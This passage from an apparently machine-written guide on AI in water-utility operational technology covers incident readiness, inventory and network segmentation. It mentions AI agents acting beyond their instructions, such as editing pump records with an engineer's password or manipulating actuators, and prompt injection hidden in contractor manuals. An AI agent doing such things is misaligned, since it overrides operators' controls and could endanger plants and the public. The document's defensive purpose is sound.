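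These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline shows. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management. A supplier that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, so the delay in publishing them also makes it harder for customers to judge a supplier's claims.

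In the amending regulation, the European Union calls the term "safety component" crucial for classifying certain systems as high-risk. *AI Act Documents* lists a revised definition of the term among the changes, so operators shouldn't rely on guides written before the 2026 amendment.

The legal category may not match the physical danger. In the worked example, the coding assistant D has the worst possible consequence, but its supplier sells it as a general programming tool, so it probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. But if the water company used a general-purpose model as part of its chlorine safety system, it could take on the supplier's duties itself. The inventory's purpose entry should therefore describe what staff use a component for, even if the sales brochure describes something else.

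### US guidance on incident readiness

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on what to do when an AI agent acts outside its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the government's new term for AI. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but note that it may also apply to those that deploy them. It has ten practices in five stages:

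- **Prepare:** install technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and make sure that the monitors themselves are reliable and secure.
- **Respond:** preserve and analyse evidence, and stop the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

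Preparation includes inventories of assets and risks. The agencies also advise organizations to limit each agent to the access it needs and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They recommend using AI to test the controls only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. For the water company, this rules out running an AI tester on the network that controls the pumps.

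The definitions may be the most useful part for a plant. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorization. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. If an agent edited pump records with an engineer's password, that would be a control incident. If the login failed because the password had expired, the attempt would be a near miss and an equally good reason to reopen the assessment.

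NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker ordered them. This makes sense for developers who want to know whether their agent misbehaves on its own. At a plant, staff may not know for days whether a contractor's document contained a hidden command, and the tank empties whether or not it did. The operator should use the same emergency procedure in both cases and determine the cause afterwards.

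Responsibility for such incidents is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a workshop held in May. The planned work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Until that work is finished, the water company should specify in its contract who will preserve C's logs, because the supplier hosts the agent and probably holds most of the evidence.

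### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is also planning guidance for operators who use AI in critical infrastructure, separate from its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note of 7 April, describes a document that would point operators to specific risk management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

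The profile is supposed to cover old equipment, widely scattered sites, limited resources, and the need for systems that behave predictably and fail safely. The examples include a diagnostic assistant that uses AI bills of materials to give reasons an auditor can trace, agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves within tested limits, and systems that monitor a plant for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified the AI. Sheh and Stanley promise practical, measurable steps for people at any level of AI expertise, but the note contains no inventory fields or assessment method.

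No draft of the profile seems to have followed the concept note by early December 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the concept note. The profile will build on NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST is revising, so the framework may change while the profile is being developed.

Operators can still influence the result. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites people from every infrastructure sector and role to join a mailing list and give feedback. In the note, NIST asks for examples of AI use, common points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. The water company could usefully describe the agent that inherited write access from the laboratory's software, leaving out the company's name and network details.

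## Why inventory and threat assessment precede segmentation and access control

The people who design the water company's zones and permissions received their one-page handover only after other staff had listed and assessed the AI components. If the company had installed firewalls first and looked for AI later, the designers would have had to guess. But some urgent measures need very little information, and several official documents put those first.

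### The facts that each control needs

A designer who groups assets into zones by their security needs has to know which assets exist and what each one needs. An asset's security needs depend on what could happen if someone misused it. A designer who saw only a list of machines might put the workstation running the coding assistant, D, in a zone with ordinary office computers, even though code that D writes can end up in the PLC that doses chlorine.

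A firewall rule allows or blocks traffic from one machine to another. The safest approach is to block every connection except those the plant needs. Twenty machines have 20 × 19 = 380 possible one-way connections. If the plant needs 30 of them, the designer has to identify those 30 and block the other 350. A recording of network traffic shows which connections exist, but not which ones the plant needs.

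Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. To apply it, an administrator needs a list of the accounts and the actions each task involves. Without this list, administrators tend to copy an account that already works, which is how component C in the worked example got write access to the historian.

| Decision | Facts it requires | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
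| Which zone a component belongs in | What it connects to, and the worst result of its misuse | Inventory and threat assessment |
| Which traffic a firewall allows | Source, destination, protocol and direction of each necessary flow | Inventory |
| What an account may do | The accounts a component uses and the actions its task requires | Inventory |
| Which actions need a person's approval | Which outputs could cause harm before something else stops them | Threat assessment |
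| Which control to build first | The size of each possible consequence | Threat assessment |

An operator doesn't need a complete inventory before it builds its first zone, because each decision depends on only part of the inventory. To write rules for the historian, for example, the designer needs to know every flow into and out of it, but not the details of a camera at a distant pumping station.

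### What goes wrong in the reverse order

Suppose the water company had bought its firewall first. Some firewalls can record traffic for a few weeks and then suggest rules that allow it. An engineer with no inventory would probably accept most of them, because blocking an unfamiliar connection might stop a pump.

The recording would include traffic from the alarm assistant, E, which contacts its vendor's cloud every five minutes. Such regular traffic looks like normal operations, so the engineer would allow it. The company would then be worse off, because the next person to review the firewall would find an approved rule and assume somebody had a reason for it.

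The recording would also miss any connection that was idle at the time. Suppose a remote pumping station has a backup radio link that carries data only when the main line fails. If the main line works throughout the recording, the backup link won't appear in it, and the firewall will block that link. Nobody notices until the main line fails months later and the control room loses contact with the station. In their April 2026 zero-trust guide, CISA and its partners warn that aggressively segmenting OT systems can disrupt critical processes and may lead to safety incidents or shutdowns.

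A third problem arises even if the firewall rules are correct. The engineer allows contractors to upload the pump manuals the plant needs. One manual contains a false pressure limit or a prompt injection, and component B passes it on to an operator. The firewall lets the file through because it came from an approved sender over an approved connection, and a firewall can't check whether a manual is accurate. To find this path, someone has to trace the text through the model to the person who acts on the answer. The remedy is to limit B to approved manuals, as the handover page specifies.

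Mistakes like these are slow to correct in a plant. CISA and its partners want changes to zero-trust policies to go through the management-of-change procedure too. *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a white paper from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group within the International Society of Automation, says that settling the zones and security measures before detailed design reduces the risk of paying for rework later.

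### The order in official guidance

CISA and its partners explain the order most clearly in their zero-trust guide, which says organizations "should begin by creating a comprehensive asset inventory" to understand their risks and design an effective architecture. Risk assessment and threat modelling follow, and their results should directly guide the controls. High-risk assets and communication paths get stricter access control, more monitoring and, where appropriate, segmentation. The guide is mainly for US government organizations, but the agencies say any organization with OT can use it.

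CISA takes the same position in a blog post about its August 2025 OT inventory guide. The post, Romans's *Helping OT Organizations to Establish Defensible Architecture and More Resilient Operations*, calls a complete and accurate inventory the "essential first step". The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which co-authored the guide, explains on its website that without an inventory, organizations don't know what they have or what they should protect.

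The main international standard on the subject, ISA/IEC 62443-3-2, has a more complicated order. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the text of the standard, has seven groups of requirements:

1. Identify the system under consideration, with its perimeter and access points.
2. Perform an initial cybersecurity risk assessment.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
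4. Compare the initial risk with the risk that the organization can tolerate.
5. Perform a detailed risk assessment of the zones and conduits if the initial risk is too high.
6. Document the security requirements, assumptions and constraints.
7. Obtain the asset owner's approval.

Designers therefore draw the zones between two risk assessments. The first, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, is a screening exercise in which assessors assume that an attack will succeed and consider only how bad the result would be. The second, detailed assessment also considers how likely each attack is. Assessors need the proposed design to judge this, because a firewall may block some attack routes. The designers may then have to revise the zones. In the alliance's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, Patrick O'Brien of the safety consultancy exida writes that operators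 should finalize the zone diagram only after the detailed assessment.

The water company's short screenings correspond roughly to the standard's initial assessment, and its full analyses to the detailed assessment, so an operator can complete the full analyses once it has a draft design. Screening should therefore come before segmentation, but the full analysis does not have to. The water company could do its full analysis early because it already had a network to analyse.

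The standard supports the inventory more firmly than the initial assessment. The workflow starts from an inventory and network drawings, and the first step updates both, including any external services. A cloud service that performs an OT function counts as part of the system. But the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance notes that designers can draw zones from fixed rules alone, and use the initial assessment to improve on them. IEC lists five such rules: separate business systems from control systems, and put safety equipment, temporarily connected devices, wireless devices and devices that connect through external networks in zones of their own. Designers can apply these rules without assessing risk, but they first need to know which devices are wireless or connect from outside.

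The joint guidance of December 2025, the only one of these documents written specifically for AI in OT, mentions inventory only under monitoring, in the last of its four principles, rather than making it the first step. Much earlier, CISA and its partners suggest checking whether an established technology would meet the need before trying a more complex one. This order makes sense for a new purchase, because a component the company decides not to buy needs no record. It works less well for AI already in the plant. Nobody at the water company could have questioned the business case for E before it showed up in the firewall log.

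### The OT Cyber Coalition's proposal

On 6 October 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, a group of security companies and infrastructure operators, proposed mandatory OT security measures for US federal agencies. Its paper, *Know It. Control It. Contain It.*, recommends a baseline that follows the order of the title. Tatyana Bolton, the coalition's executive director, told Greig (2026) that "you can't secure what you can't see". His article, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, lists the baseline's parts as visibility into OT assets, segmentation, remote access controls, configuration baselines, incident preparedness, and backup and recovery.

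However, this list of parts does not set a schedule. *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the coalition also names priority controls, including changing default passwords, multi-factor authentication, segmentation and backups. The coalition asked CISA to emphasize these alongside enforcement of existing inventory requirements. So the proposal supports doing inventory and segmentation together at least as much as it supports finishing one before starting the other.

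The coalition wants CISA to issue the measures as a binding operational directive, which would apply to federal civilian agencies but not to private or municipal utilities. Even agencies can ignore such directives without much consequence. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* cites a government audit of an earlier directive on cloud security. At the June 2025 deadline, 88 of 102 agencies had not implemented all of the mandatory policies, and 78 still hadn't by the following February. The auditors concluded that no enforcement mechanism exists.

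The coalition expects the directive to influence utilities anyway by showing them what the government considers good practice. In *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026), Michael Garcia, the coalition's policy director, says the directive would also help owners and operators decide what to ask of their providers.

### The case for reducing exposure first

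CISA itself used a different order in an alert of 30 November 2026. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concerns ARTEX and similar AI attack tools, which CISA had by then encountered in numerous incidents. CISA urges organizations to act immediately, and the first group of actions is called "Reduce Exposure":

- Limit the number of assets that face the internet.
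- Install security updates promptly, starting with the most serious flaws.
- Adopt multi-factor authentication that resists phishing.
- Give accounts and processes the minimum permissions they need.
- Segment networks.

The alert lists segmentation and access control in the first group of measures, followed by better detection and incident response plans. It has no separate inventory step.

The argument for starting with inventory and threat assessment is that attacks move quickly. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* cites a Microsoft report on a group that used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' Microsoft 365 accounts. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. An inventory takes weeks. Patrick Miller, who wrote the article, argues that plants can't install updates fast enough to keep up, but that owners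 do control whether their equipment is reachable from the internet. He cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which counted 134,000 exposed control-system hosts. Miller's firm advises utilities on security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but disconnecting equipment requires few purchases.

The attacks on US water utilities in the summer of 2026 affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Greig reports that many of the devices involved should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. An AI inventory would not have protected a utility whose pump controller anyone could reach without a password. Starks notes that the OT Cyber Coalition doesn't claim its own proposal would have prevented the attacks either.

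A utility has good reason to close obvious security holes before taking inventory. Even without knowing how many controllers it has, it can decide that none should accept connections from the open internet or keep the manufacturer's password. It can search for its own exposed devices from outside, using the same scanning services attackers use.

In a plant, exposure and authentication are the parts of CISA's alert to deal with this week, because the other measures need more information. An administrator can't confirm that an account has the minimum permissions without knowing what the account is for, and a hurried attempt to segment the plant's network may cut the backup radio link. CISA wrote the alert for organizations of all kinds, most of which can tolerate a broken connection for an afternoon, but a plant may not be able to.

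The water attacks may also be partly due to poor inventory. Romans writes that attackers often get in through forgotten devices, old firmware or weakly segmented networks. It isn't clear how many of the utilities knew their devices were online. If a contractor installed a mobile modem in 2015 and nobody recorded it, the utility wouldn't know to disconnect it.

### The order of the SANS controls

Security staff who want to begin with network design can also cite a well-known SANS Institute list, *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls*. Lee and Conway (2022) chose its five measures by analysing recent attacks on industrial companies. The list starts with an incident response plan, then a defensible architecture (a network design that separates and isolates critical systems), and only then network visibility and monitoring, followed by secure remote access and vulnerability management.

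Inventory can precede segmentation even though architecture comes before visibility on this list. ASIS International's *5 Critical Controls for Industrial System Security* (2024), a summary by an association of security professionals, includes identifying and inventorying assets in defensible architecture, just before segmentation. Dark Reading's *5 Critical Components of Effective ICS/OT Security* likewise says that the architecture should support asset identification as well as segmentation. The visibility control mostly covers continuous traffic monitoring, which can add to an inventory but isn't the only way to start one.

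Whether the list is a sequence is also debatable. Lee and Conway describe the controls as measures that organizations can combine and adapt to their own risks. But *Five Critical Controls*, from Robert M. Lee's company Dragos, tells operators to start with the incident response plan, then build the architecture, and then add monitoring.

It is reasonable to start with an incident response plan, since an attack may come before the other work is finished. Even a short plan has to list the systems staff can disconnect and who may authorize it, so writing one produces some of the first inventory entries.

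### Plants that are already segmented

Few operators can choose whether to start with inventory or segmentation, because most already have some segmentation in place. CISA and its partners note that OT engineers have separated critical functions for decades, and that older systems often have air gaps, virtual networks and restricted access to sensitive zones. In practice, most plants have to decide when to change their existing zones.

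An operator should keep those zones while it takes inventory. Removing an undocumented firewall would be as unwise as adding one without an inventory. But the zones may no longer match the plant. For example, their designers may have assumed that only planners would read the historian's data, and a language model in a supplier's cloud may now read it too. The agencies also warn that people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive access rules. Comparing the existing rules with the new inventory is usually a better first project than designing new zones.

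Existing controls also help with the inventory. When a firewall blocks an unexpected connection, its log may be the first sign of an unlisted component. So the inventory and the controls partly depend on each other, though the plant needs some knowledge of its systems to write the first rules safely.

### Inventories that are never finished

The best practical argument against a strict order is that the inventory may never be complete. In 2023, the White House budget office told federal agencies to list their networked OT and other connected devices by September 2024. According to Mascellino, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 22 civilian agencies and reported in September 2026 that only seven had fully met the requirements. If the other 15 had postponed segmentation until their lists were complete, they would still have lacked it two years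 after the deadline. AI components change faster than the equipment these agencies were trying to list.

An inventory also protects nothing unless operators act on it. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells tools for updating connected devices, told Mascellino that the coalition's goals leave out remediation, and that agencies without automated updates would build up more work than their staff could handle. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells segmentation products, replied in effect that many industrial devices can't be updated quickly, so operators should limit how far an attacker can move from one of them. Each man recommends what his company sells, but both are right that an inventory isn't enough.

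These are reasons to limit the first inventory, but not to skip it. Since each rule depends only on facts about the assets it affects, staff can list a few important components, protect them, and then list more. Romans recommends this for OT in general, starting with the most critical assets and extending the list until it is complete. In *ICS/OT Network Visibility*, SANS instructor Dean Parsons recommends a similar approach to monitoring, starting with the assets that are most critical and that attackers target most often. He warns that organizations that can't see how these assets communicate may be making security decisions with little engineering context.

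An organization should decide who is responsible for OT before it starts on the inventory or the controls, which costs nothing and takes one meeting. Often neither the IT department nor the people who run the buildings or the plant take responsibility for it. Dave Williams of the security company Elisity told Greig that every other recommendation on the coalition's list assumes that someone is accountable for acting on it.

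### Evidence on whether the order matters

No published study seems to have measured whether operators who take inventory first have fewer incidents than those who segment first. The recommendations rest on engineering logic and the experience of people who respond to attacks. The SANS list comes closest to having an empirical basis because it draws on an analysis of past attacks. Such an analysis can show which controls would have helped, but not the best order to install them in.

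Such a study would be difficult because, as O'Brien notes in the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance article, there are no well-maintained, up-to-date records of cybersecurity incidents from which to estimate how likely an attack is. Simply comparing the seven federal agencies that completed their inventories with the other 15 would also mislead. The seven probably have more staff and money for security, so if they had fewer incidents, the inventory might not be the reason.

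The dependency argument holds without this kind of evidence, because it follows from the definitions of a zone, a firewall rule and a permission. How much harm the wrong order causes in practice remains unknown. An experienced engineer may guess most of the necessary flows correctly, and starting with the firewall would then cause only a few faults and some rework. The guesses are likely to be worse for AI components, because they are newer and many were added without the engineer's knowledge.

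### A workable sequence

The following schedule would suit a utility about the size of the water company. The times are rough estimates, and a larger operator might need to run the later stages separately at each site.

| Stage | Time | Needed beforehand | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate measures | Week 1 | A person in charge | No controller or operator's screen is reachable from the open internet |
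| First pass | Weeks 2 to 5 | A list of unacceptable outcomes | The time is up, whatever is still unknown |
| Design for the worst consequences | Weeks 6 to 12 | Records and screenings for the components concerned | The new rules have survived a full cycle of normal work |
| Repetition | Every three months | Results of the previous round | Never |

In the first week, the person in charge looks up the company's public internet addresses in a scanning service. They also ask the telephone company for a list of every data line and SIM card it bills for, which can reveal modems at remote stations. Before disconnecting anything, they check with the maintenance crew to find out who uses it. An on-call engineer may rely on a control screen exposed to the internet to restart a pump at night, and will need secure remote access or somebody who can drive to the station instead.

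Staff also change default passwords and require multi-factor authentication for remote access. They store the new passwords where the night shift can get them in an emergency, since CISA and its partners treat emergency access to OT as non-negotiable. They back up the PLC programs and settings where an attacker on the network can't reach them.

For AI, the most useful immediate measure is a freeze. Until the first pass is over, nobody connects a new AI component, gives an existing one a new tool, or expands what it can write to. The company can announce the freeze before it knows what AI it has. It can also switch off any known AI feature that nobody uses. Each of these jobs should add a line to the inventory, even if it's only a device's name and location.

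The first pass concentrates on the AI components that could cause an unacceptable outcome. For each of these, staff fill in as many of the essential inventory fields as they can and do a short screening. Other components get a name, an owner and the note "not yet assessed".

A fixed end date matters more than a complete inventory, because there will always be another vendor who hasn't answered. When the time is up, the team assumes the worst about anything still unknown. If nobody can say whether an assistant can write to the historian, the designers assume it can. A harmless tool may lose its connection for a while, which gives its owner a reason to find the answer.

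The designers then protect the components whose compromise would have the worst consequences, starting at the water company with D and the PLC that doses chlorine. They first run the new firewall rules in a mode that only records what the firewall would block. Operators and engineers review the entries and explain the ones they recognize. The trial should include the end of a month, when staff run reports, and a deliberate test of every backup link. The company then starts enforcing the rules during a maintenance window, with an engineer ready to reverse them.

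CISA and its partners recommend that each zone be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks, so the dosing PLC should keep operating safely if the firewall cuts off everything else. They also recommend that operators set read and write permissions for individual values inside a PLC where the equipment allows it. The company could let several programs read the chlorine limit but allow only the engineering workstation to change it.

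The assessors can complete the full analysis of D once the draft design exists. If the draft allows D's code to reach the workstation only through one folder, they should look for other routes, such as an engineer copying a file with a USB stick because the folder is too slow. If they find one that matters, the designers change the zone or the procedure before anyone buys more equipment.

Every three months, staff take the next components from the list, add what they have learned and check the existing rules against it. CISA and its partners advise operators to treat segmentation as a policy they keep enforcing rather than a single architectural decision. The firewall's log of blocked connections is a good place to begin each round, since every unexplained entry is either an unlisted component or a necessary flow that the rules don't allow. If a software update switches E on again, for example,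 the SCADA server will try to reach the vendor's cloud every five minutes, but this time the firewall will block and log each attempt, and staff will recognize the entries.
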